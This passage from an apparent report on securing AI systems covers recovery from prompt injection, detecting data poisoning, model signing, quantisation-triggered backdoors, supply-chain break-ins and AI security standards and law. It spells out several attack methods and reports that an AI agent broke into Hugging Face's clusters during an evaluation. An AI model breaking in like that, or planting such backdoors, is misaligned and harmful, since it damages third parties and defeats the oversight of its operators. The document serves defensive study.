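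To recover, the engineers first remove the email from every mailbox and search index, along with any notes created because of it. They also stop the assistant from sending files to outside addresses, because blocking the sender alone would leave the weakness in place. They then attack the repaired system with the original email and new versions written to defeat the repair. If these attacks fail, they restore access for a few users first and watch the tool calls closely. The airport may also have a legal duty to report the incident.

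### Missing ground truth

Operators monitoring a model often can't find out whether it was right, because the correct answer, called the ground truth, may arrive late or never. Rao and colleagues quote a paper that describes ground-truth labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment.

Suppose an airport scanner screens 300,000 bags in a month and flags 15,000. Officers open all the flagged bags and find 30 weapons. The airport knows that 0.2% of its alarms were real, but it doesn't know what share of weapons the scanner caught. That share is 97% if one weapon got through and 10% if 270 did, and the records of the opened bags would be the same in either case.

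Officers could open a random sample of the bags that didn't raise an alarm. If they opened 1,000 of these 285,000 bags and found nothing, they could say with 95% confidence only that the scanner had missed fewer than about 850 weapons. To bring that limit down to ten, they would have to open about a quarter of the bags. Sending test weapons through the scanner is cheaper, and the testers always know the correct answer, but it tests only the ways of packing a weapon that they thought of.

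Operators may not learn of a model's mistake until months later. Suppose police find a weapon three months after an airport scanner missed it. To work out what went wrong, the airport needs the original scan and the version of the model that checked it, which it may have replaced by then. In the meantime, it would have recorded the bag as harmless. If engineers used that record to retrain the model, they would teach it to miss the same kind of weapon again.

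A fall in alarms may mean that smugglers have given up or that they have found a way of packing that the scanner misses. Without ground truth, operators cannot tell which from the alarm count.

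## Managing changes from data collection to retirement

The records that help investigators explain a model's mistake can also reveal whether an adversary changed its data, weights or software.

Suppose a security company sells a malware classifier, a model that scores each new file on a customer's computer and quarantines files that score above a threshold. The company collects sample files, trains the model on them, sends it to customers and replaces it every month. A malware writer could gain from interfering at any stage.

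| Stage | What an adversary could change | Record or check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Sample files or their labels | A hash of each file, a log of who set each label |
| Training | The code, a software library, the starting model or the weights | A bill of materials, logs of who changed what |
| Release | The model file on its way to customers | A digital signature |
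| Update | Customers' feedback, or a compressed copy of the model | A log of who sent the feedback, old attacks repeated on the exact version customers will run |
| Retirement | An old copy still in use | An inventory of copies and access keys |

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short number calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 256 bits, and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different result. The company can record a hash when each sample arrives and calculate it again before training. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed, but this check can't detect samples that were already poisoned when they arrived.

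An intruder who can edit both the samples and the list of hashes can make them match, so the company should restrict write access to both. For example, it could let staff who label samples add new labels but not overwrite old ones, and let only a separate team edit the list. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides security duties among eight roles, including data engineers, who manage the data securely, and a specialist who tests security and handles incidents.

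A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The company signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A model usually consists of several files, so CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition, recommends signing a manifest, which is a list of the files' hashes. If *M* is the manifest, *s* the signature, *K* the company's public key and *h_i* the listed hash of file *F_i*, the customer's software should load the model only if

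Verify(*K*, *M*, *s*) is true and SHA-256(*F_i*) = *h_i* for every *i*

The check should happen just before loading, because someone could alter the files after an earlier check. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that developers can use for this check on models of any size and format.

A valid signature on a model's files proves that someone with the company's private key signed them and that nobody has changed them since. This protects customers from a website that swaps the model for another. It doesn't prove that the model is accurate, robust or free of backdoors. If an employee adds a backdoor to the weights before the company signs them, the signature will still be valid.

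CoSAI advises signing a model as early as possible and again at publication. A company can then compare the two signed manifests to see whether the weights changed in between. Neither signature would reveal that an employee had poisoned the training data.

Producers can also sign statements about how they made a model or how it scored on a test. Customers still have to take the producer's word, but if a statement turns out to be false, they know which producer to stop trusting. *Position* (Meiklejohn, 2025) proposes using Sigstore, a system for making open-source software supply chains more transparent, so that publishers can sign models and prove properties of their training data.

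### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the datasets, the starting model and the software libraries, with the version and hash of each. It helps a company respond to an attack faster, though it won't stop one. If researchers discover that one version of a library steals passwords, the company can search its lists for that version instead of asking every engineer.

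These lists are only as complete as the information people supply. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged. Uploaders had named a parent, meaning the model theirs was built from, for only 22.2% of them. Some of the rest were probably trained from scratch, but others may have an unnamed parent. The researchers also found 419 models that others had built from the flagged ones, not counting any whose makers didn't name the parent.

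### Model files that run code

Opening a model can be dangerous even if nobody uses its predictions. Many Python programs save models in the pickle format, and a pickle file can contain instructions that the computer carries out while loading it. A malicious model could therefore take over the malware-detection company's training server as soon as it is loaded.

Safetensors avoids this by storing only the weights. The company then needs separate code that describes the network's structure, and it has to trust whoever wrote it. Developers often keep the riskier format anyway. Nguyen and colleagues describe a flagged text classifier with over 655,000 downloads. Only four of the 24 models fine-tuned from it had moved to Safetensors.

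Some tools try to store the whole model safely by describing its structure as data. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found six previously unknown flaws in two such tools, Keras and Skops. Each let a model file run an attacker's code. The developers have since fixed all six. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code", and the underlying difficulty remains because a tool that can rebuild any model from a description must be able to run a wide range of functions.

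With Hugging Face's permission, the team also uploaded its six test attacks to see whether the site's scanners would catch them. Two received the label "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the Skops format. The scanners also flagged some harmless Keras models. The malware company should therefore first open outside models on an isolated machine that holds no passwords, whatever their label.

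### Two break-ins in 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use many language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), they got the publishing credentials by first compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran when building its software.

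LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the harmful versions were available for about 40 minutes, while Snyk says about three hours. People download the package roughly 3.4 million times a day. At an even rate, that is about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours, although many of those would have been of older, harmless versions.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged image were unaffected. Its developers had pinned each dependency to an exact version, so the image didn't pick up the new releases. A signature might also have helped if the attackers couldn't reach the signing key. If the key had been stored with the publishing credentials, the attackers could have signed the malicious versions too.

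The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset containing code that Hugging Face's software ran while processing it. The intruder then took credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend (Help Net Security, *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) has acknowledged that its own models carried out the intrusion during an evaluation.

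Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models or datasets, and it checked its published software packages, but it was still investigating when it announced this. A customer who had recorded the hashes of its models before July could check them for changes without relying on Hugging Face's findings. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

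### Why every update needs new tests

Retraining can change the score of any file, so a higher overall detection rate may hide new weaknesses. Suppose the old classifier catches 980 of 1,000 test attacks and the new one catches 985. The new classifier might catch 15 attacks that the old one missed but miss 10 that the old one caught. An adversary who has one of those 10 files can now use it against every customer. The company should list the attacks that the new classifier has started to miss and have testers design attacks against it.

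Fine-tuning can remove a protection that an earlier developer built in. Souly and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned data to make it comply with harmful requests. That was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show how much protection ordinary fine-tuning removes. But clean fine-tuning erased most of the preference that Graf and colleagues had planted, and a company has no reason to assume that fine-tuning will weaken only unwanted behaviour.

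Compression can also change a model's decisions. To run the classifier on cheap laptops, the company might use quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Suppose it rounds every weight to the nearest 0.1, and a malware file scores 1.8 both before and after rounding, above the detection threshold of 0.5. The adversary then adds 20 harmless features to the file, each with a weight of −0.051. In the original model, these lower the score to 0.78, so the file is still detected. In the quantised model, each weight is rounded to −0.1, so the score falls to −0.2 and the file is missed.

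- In the original model, the score is 1.8 − 20 × 0.051 = 0.78, and the classifier quarantines the file.
- In the compressed model, each −0.051 becomes −0.1, so the score is 1.8 − 20 × 0.1 = −0.2, and the file gets through.

Quantisation compresses a model by rounding its weights, and these small changes can add up across a network. An adversary who supplies the original model can choose its weights so that a backdoor works only after rounding. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites research that used this attack against language models and object detectors. Testing the original model would miss such a backdoor. Compression also changes the files' hashes, so whoever compresses the model has to sign it again, and should test the compressed version before signing.

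Retraining on customers' feedback gives outsiders a way to influence the labels. If customers can report that the classifier has quarantined a harmless file, a malware author can open 50 accounts and report his own file as harmless from each. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, point out that people have been trying for decades to manipulate recommendation algorithms. The company could have analysts check disputed files and limit how much any group of new accounts can affect the training data.

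### Staged release and rollback

A company can limit the harm from a bad update by sending it to a few customers first. Suppose the new classifier wrongly quarantines an important file on one computer in 500. If 1,000 computers get the update first, the chance that none of them has the problem is

(1 − 1/500)^1,000 ≈ 13.5%

With 3,000 computers, the chance falls to about 0.2%. This works for faults that turn up in ordinary use, but it won't reveal a backdoor unless somebody happens to use the trigger, and an adversary can wait to use it until every customer has the update.

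If the update causes trouble, the company can roll back to the previous model. It needs to have kept that model's threshold and the code that turns files into features, because the old weights may produce meaningless results with the new code. The older model may also miss malware that the newer one had learned to catch. An adversary might provoke a rollback by distributing harmless files that set off false alarms.

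An attacker who controls a download server could also offer customers last year's classifier as if it were new, because its signature is still valid. To prevent this, the company can put a version number in the signed manifest and have customers' software refuse any model older than the current one unless the company has signed an order to roll back.

### Reporting a flaw

Suppose a researcher discovers that adding the same block of harmless text to almost any malware gets it past a company's classifier. In coordinated disclosure, she tells the company privately, the company prepares a fix, and they publish the details once customers can protect themselves. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own number, so that everyone knows which flaw is being discussed.

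This system works well for flaws in ordinary code. The Keras flaws received CVE numbers, and users can protect themselves by installing a corrected version. However, when Digregorio and colleagues reported one of the flaws to Google's security team, the team marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said it no longer considered Keras's safe mode a security boundary. The researchers then went to the Keras developers, who fixed it.

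Flaws in what a model has learned fit less well into processes designed for ordinary software vulnerabilities. Musser and colleagues give several reasons in their summary of a July 2022 workshop of security and AI specialists. It is often unclear what counts as a flaw. For example, a person wearing sunglasses can defeat face recognition without meaning to. A company may retrain its model constantly or adapt it for each customer, so an attack or a fix that works on one version may not work on another. Retraining may also be expensive, make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, or fail to remove the flaw.

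They therefore expect companies to leave some systems running with known flaws and concentrate on limiting the harm. The malware company could strip out the added text before scoring a file, or send files with large blocks of unused text to a second detector, without changing the model's weights. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, received a CVE number even though it relied on a language model's inability to separate instructions from data. Microsoft could patch the product without solving that general problem.

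MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a different kind of record called ATLAS, which catalogues the methods adversaries use against AI systems. It includes case studies of real incidents and researchers' demonstrations, among them the evasion of Cylance's malware detector. Customers can look up a CVE number to check whether a product needs updating, but the malware company's testers would find ATLAS more useful for deciding which attacks to try on next month's model.

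### What developers do in practice

Developers seem to rely heavily on labels and default settings. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 62 people and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. On a scale of 1 to 10, their average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 when the code switched on safe mode. The number who worried that the model might run harmful code fell from 44 to 8, although the researchers had found ways to make models run such code with safe mode on. The survey was small and covered individuals, so it provides little evidence about the rules that companies set.

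Nguyen and colleagues found that 3,757 of their 16,977 flagged models (22.1%) appeared in public code across 5,040 GitHub projects. They then analysed 1,156 Python files for common ways of using these models, and none of the patterns they found included a check on where the model came from.

These figures need some caution. The flags came from Protect AI, whose scanner also marked harmless models as suspicious in the tests by Digregorio and colleagues. The most frequently mentioned model was a test file that Hugging Face made. The pattern search kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each software framework, so it would have missed a check that only a few projects used. A company might also check models before they reach the code. The study is good evidence that such checks are uncommon in public projects, but it doesn't show that nobody makes them.

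### Retiring the model

When the anti-malware company retires its classifier, copies will remain on customers' computers, test servers and backup disks. An old copy that still protects a forgotten server no longer gets updates, so malware authors have unlimited time to find files it misses. The company needs an inventory to find such copies, and should set a date after which the software warns customers that the model is outdated.

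Attacks built on the old weights may also transfer to the new model, so the company should delete spare copies of those weights. It should also cancel the passwords and keys that only the old system used, and keep control of the web addresses from which customers' software downloads updates. If it lets an address expire, a stranger can buy it, as could have happened with the expired domains in public image datasets.

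A company that retires a classifier shouldn't delete everything, because a customer may later discover that malware got in while the classifier was running. The company can keep one copy offline, with the signed manifest and training records, and limit access to the people who investigate incidents.

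## Standards and laws for AI security

Suppose an airport asks two scanner makers to show that their products are secure. One sends a certificate from an auditor who examined how the company manages AI risks. The other sends a report on 500 attempts by hired testers to get weapons past its scanner. The certificate shows that the first company is well organised, and the report shows how the second company's scanner performed against one team of attackers.

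What a supplier can prove by conforming to a document depends on the kind of document.

- Guidance is advice from a government agency or a standards body. Anyone can claim to follow it, and usually nobody checks.
- A management-system standard sets rules for running an organisation, such as who is responsible for a risk and how staff correct mistakes. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows the rules, but the certificate covers the company and not the behaviour of any one model.
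- A technical standard sets requirements for a product or a method for testing it. If there is a test with a pass mark, conformity shows that the product passed that test.
- A control catalogue is a long menu of security controls. An assessor can confirm that the chosen ones are in place.
- A law creates duties that a regulator can enforce. The wording is often too general to test directly, so technical standards supply the detail.

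### NIST's control overlays

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies must use for most of their systems. An agency starts with a baseline, a preselected set of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, and adjusts it. An overlay is a set of adjustments for one kind of system.

NIST began work on control overlays for AI in 2025 under the name COSAiS. According to the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST renamed the project COSIS on 20 October 2026 because an executive order directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST plans five use cases: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for developers.

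None of the overlays is ready. NIST first hoped to publish a draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, and later moved the target to June 2026. In early December 2026 the project page still listed no public draft. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

The most detailed text so far is NIST's (2026) outline of the overlay for predictive models, prepared for a January workshop. One of its two examples is a model that screens job applicants' CVs and learns from later interviews and hires. Outsiders write the inputs to such a model, and some of that text ends up in its training data.

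NIST's outline has draft text for 11 controls, six of which go beyond the moderate baseline. For least privilege, NIST suggests giving each training pipeline and monitoring agent its own identity, with access only to the data it needs. For impact analysis, NIST warns that a minor configuration change can significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. A longer list of candidate controls includes penetration testing, provenance and fail-safe procedures.

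NIST puts the AI-specific material for all 11 controls in the "discussion", which explains a control without adding a requirement. It also proposes when to run vulnerability scanning, one of the 11, but leaves the required text of every control unchanged. If the final version keeps this form, an agency could meet all the written requirements and ignore most of the advice about AI.

The outline also assumes a system of moderate impact, which NIST intends to revisit. Federal rules class a system as high impact if its failure could do severe or catastrophic harm, so an explosives detector would probably need a stricter starting point.

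### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's other project, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is broader and less technical. It sorts advice on AI under the outcomes of NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, such as controlling access or recovering from an incident. The advice covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The profile proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome in each of these areas.

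Some of the advice from Megas and colleagues is specific. They suggest that in most applications an agent's ability to run arbitrary code should be restricted, isolated, subject to approval or removed. They also want incident plans to cover restoring earlier versions of a model and perhaps of its dataset. Elsewhere they write only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. That is reasonable for physical security, such as locking a server room, but less convincing for learning from security tests, where securing AI systems gets only priority 3 and the AI-specific advice is one sentence about red teaming and testing with suppliers.

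The profile is an "initial preliminary draft", which precedes the first full public draft. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST (2026) arranged working sessions in the spring to discuss changes. In mid-November, NIST's project page, *Cyber AI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

NIST's draft profile for AI cybersecurity is voluntary, but it could still matter in court. Betancourt (2026), in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, describes the profile as recommended considerations rather than particular requirements, but thinks customers and regulators tend to view organisations that follow such texts as more secure. A legal alert, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, goes further and suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may treat the profile as a benchmark for reasonable care. These are lawyers' predictions, and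 the draft may change before anyone relies on it.

NIST also plans to update its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a proposed part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Both parts might apply when an agent breaks into another company without anyone's instruction, as OpenAI's did, because the break-in is a cybersecurity incident for that company and also a malfunction for the agent's operator.

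### International guidance and standards

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies have published joint guides. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) covers the life cycle from design to operation. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is for organisations that run models built by others. The agencies recommend that these organisations verify a model's files before using it, protect its weights and retest it after changes.

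*AI Data Security* (2025) deals most directly with poisoning. It warns about attackers who buy expired web domains listed in public datasets, and recommends hashes and signatures. The agencies that published it have also issued guidance on AI agents. All of this guidance is voluntary, and no assessor certifies that a company has followed it.

A company that wants something more formal can use ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard also known as EN 304 223. It sets out 13 principles for the design, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement of AI systems, which include assessing threats, securing the supply chain, documenting data and prompts, and testing. Provisions that use the word "shall" are mandatory for anyone who claims conformity. A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess conformity.

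ETSI built on a code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. One provision requires developers who use training data from public sources to document where the data came from and how they obtained it, because they will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. Like a bill of materials, these records help a developer trace a problem but don't prevent it.

ETSI adopted EN 304 223, a standard for the cyber security of AI models and systems, on 8 December 2025. It gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw conflicting ones, but this requirement doesn't oblige companies to follow it. The standard's entry in the Estonian catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports.

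Four documents from ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, do different jobs.

- ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a management-system standard for organisations that build or use AI, and auditors can certify companies against it. A company needs policies, risk assessments, assigned responsibilities and a way to correct problems.
- ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) describes the processes of an AI system's life cycle, extending older standards for software and systems engineering.
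- ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks. Its first part is an overview, and its second (2023) explains how to use formal methods, such as the proofs that verification tools attempt. Engineers can use it to state and check a claim about a range of inputs, but they have to choose the range themselves.
- ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft in 2025, so anyone who wants to cite it in a contract should first check its status with ISO.

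### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes some of this advice legally binding. Most of its security requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include models for screening job applicants, certain border-control tools, and safety components of critical infrastructure.

Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. "Where appropriate", providers must also take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but the general duty to resist outsiders is broad enough to cover it.

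Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical limit on how often an attack may succeed. Article 13 requires providers to state in their instructions the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested the system. Buyers should therefore learn what the provider tested, and can judge whether that was enough. For most uses on the high-risk list, including recruitment, providers assess their own conformity and no outside body has to check.

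Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. This is difficult when nobody finds out which answers were wrong, a problem practitioners also raised in NIST's survey of monitoring. The duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data held by police forces that use the system, so a provider may never learn how criminals evaded it.

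The EU's AI Act applies to airport baggage scanners only indirectly. The EU regulates aviation security equipment separately, and the Act requires the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes detailed specifications for AI in that equipment. The Act treats cars and aircraft similarly.

None of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The EU has delayed them to December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Article 55 sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. These developers must carry out and document adversarial testing, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders.

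### The European standard that is to fill in the detail

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity: regulators assume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. This applies only after the standard is finished and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, whose scope repeats Article 15's list of attacks almost word for word. It applies to organisations that put high-risk systems on the market, and the German standards body DIN notes that it covers security specific to AI rather than conventional cybersecurity. The standard is also meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a safeguard achieves its goal. If these criteria are good, they would fill a gap in Article 15, which has none.

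According to DIN, the draft standard prEN 18282 came out on 15 May 2026 and public comments closed on 15 July. The final standard does not appear to be available yet. CEN and CENELEC are trying to speed up their AI standards by letting some skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments on a standard that skips the vote have to wait for the next version. A gap that a reviewer points out could therefore remain in the first edition. It is unclear whether prEN 18282 will skip the vote, because the Lithuanian standards body lists a formal vote among the draft's stages.

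A second draft, prEN 18286, covers quality management. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that it should give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. That presumption wouldn't establish that a product meets Article 15. In late 2025, the draft's catalogue entry listed its publication date as 31 January 2027.

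The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Text | Scope | Life-cycle stage | What an assessor can test | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays | Five kinds of AI use and development | Training, deployment, maintenance | Whether each control is in place | No public draft; agencies could adopt them later |
| Cyber AI Profile | Any organisation affected by AI | All | Little, since it lists outcomes and advice | Voluntary; preliminary draft |
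| Joint agency guides | Developers, operators, data, agents | All, across the series | Particular practices, such as hashing | Advice |
| EN 304 223 | AI systems, except for research only | Design to retirement | Its "shall" provisions | Voluntary; in force as a standard |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations | All | Management procedures | Voluntary; auditors can certify |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | AI engineering | All | Whether processes exist | Voluntary; published |
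| ISO/IEC 24029 | Neural networks | Mainly testing | A stated robustness property | Voluntary; two parts published by 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Threats to AI systems | All | Little, since it is guidance | Advice; draft in 2025 |
| prEN 18282 | High-risk AI systems | All | Its promised "objective criteria" | Draft |
| AI Act, Articles 15 and 72 | High-risk AI systems | Design to end of use | Documents, test results, monitoring | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

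### What three texts require against data poisoning

The company uses interview results to retrain the CV-screening model from NIST's outline. A recruiter who accepts bribes could mark as successful every applicant whose CV mentions an obscure chess club. The model would learn to favour the club's name, and applicants who pay the recruiter later would only have to add it to their CVs.

| Text | What it asks for | Evidence an assessor could accept |
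|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | The usual encryption and backups for stored data, including clean copies of training datasets | Access records, and a rehearsal in which staff restore an old dataset and retrain the model |
| NIST overlay outline, control SI-04(02) | Automated monitoring that identifies attempts at poisoning and alerts staff | Logs, and a trial in which the assessor plants false records and waits for an alert |
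| AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning | A threat model, reasons for choosing each measure, and results of poisoning tests |

The profile's advice would do little against this recruiter. Megas and colleagues write that the safeguards against poisoning are the same as for other software, namely encryption and backups. But the recruiter has permission to enter interview results, so encryption doesn't stop him. Backups help only if the company knows when he started entering false records, because any later copy contains them too.

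The overlay outline addresses the problem more directly because it covers activity on the training data itself. However, the required text of SI-04(02) calls only for automated tools that help analyse events in near real time, so an ordinary intrusion detector could satisfy it without examining any labels. NIST links this control to only one attack code, the one its taxonomy uses for model extraction, which may be a mistake in an unfinished draft.

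Article 15 covers the whole problem but leaves the provider to decide what is appropriate. An assessor who wanted better evidence than a list of measures could ask how likely the company is to catch the recruiter. Suppose a second person rechecks a random 2% of interview results and would recognise any false one. If the recruiter has entered *k* false results, the chance that she checks at least one of them is roughly

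1 − 0.98^*k*

The chance of catching him is 87% if there are 100 false results but only 33% if there are 20. To find out how many he needs, the assessor could train copies of the model with more and more false results until the chess club's name starts to work. If 20 are enough, the company would have to recheck about 14% of results to have a 95% chance of catching him. An assessor could run this experiment under any of the three texts, but none of the passages in the table requires it.

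### Military and national-security systems

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. A scanner sold only to guard air bases is therefore outside the Act. If the maker also sells it for civilian use, the exclusion no longer covers the whole product. The exclusion doesn't cover ordinary police work either.

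The Act's preamble describes international law as the more suitable framework for military AI. But a legal review of a new weapon examines whether soldiers can use it lawfully, and only indirectly whether an enemy can deceive it. Governments set the more specific rules themselves, such as JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI.

NIST's authority over US government systems does not cover national-security systems. A separate committee sets the security rules for those systems, although it takes its controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. The Pentagon could therefore reuse the AI overlays but is not required to.

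The US rule closest to a test of resistance to attack is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires developers to test these weapons realistically enough to show that they work as intended against adversaries who adapt and use practical countermeasures. This requirement is stronger than any in the civilian texts above because the adversary is part of the test. But it sets no minimum success rate, and DARPA's description of battlefield risks to AI as "largely unknown" suggests that testers have little experience to draw on. The directive also doesn't cover most military AI, such as software that sorts intelligence reports.

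Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, many defence contractors must show that they protect sensitive government information on their own networks. That makes it harder for a spy to steal a model's weights, but an assessor can pass a contractor without testing the model. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework will bind suppliers once the Pentagon writes it into their contracts.

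### Certifying a process or testing resistance

Critics of these standards object that auditors certify a company's process, which doesn't show whether attacks on its systems will work. For example, under the control on quality metrics in NIST's outline, an organisation is expected not to deploy a model until it meets certain metrics, which can include resilience against "known attack types". But the organisation chooses the metrics, so it could require its email assistant to resist 99% of a fixed list of old prompt injections, pass that test, and still deploy a defence that an adaptive attacker beats almost every time.

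Defenders of process standards reply that there is no agreed measure of resistance to replace them. Their case is consistent with Article 15, under which the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Experimental results also support it. CAISI's success rate against one agent rose from 11% to 81% when the testers wrote new attacks, so the same product could have passed or failed a 15% limit on successful attacks depending on who tested it. RobustBench's scores are more stable, but they apply to small pixel changes and don't predict resistance to printed stickers. A fixed test would also encourage suppliers to train for that test.

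This is a good argument against a universal pass mark, but a weaker one against requiring attack testing at all. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, does not use a single success rate. Evaluators attack the product themselves, and the certificate reflects how capable an attacker they assumed, judged by time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment.

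A standard for AI could do the same. It could require independent testers who know the defence, set a minimum number of hours and queries for them, and require the supplier to publish the attack success rate with its unit. Two suppliers' results would still not be perfectly comparable, because some testers are better than others. Testing would also be expensive for small companies, especially if they had to repeat it after every significant update. The "objective criteria" in prEN 18282 could move towards this kind of testing, or they could amount to a list of documents to check.

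Process rules would still be necessary even with good attack tests. The LiteLLM and Cline break-ins both involved compromised publishing credentials. Testing a model's robustness would not have revealed that weakness, but an audit of how the companies handle credentials might have. The airport with two suppliers should therefore ask the certified company for the results of adaptive attacks on its scanner. It should ask the company with the red-team report how it will control and retest the next update, because the results of the 500 attempts apply only to the version tested.
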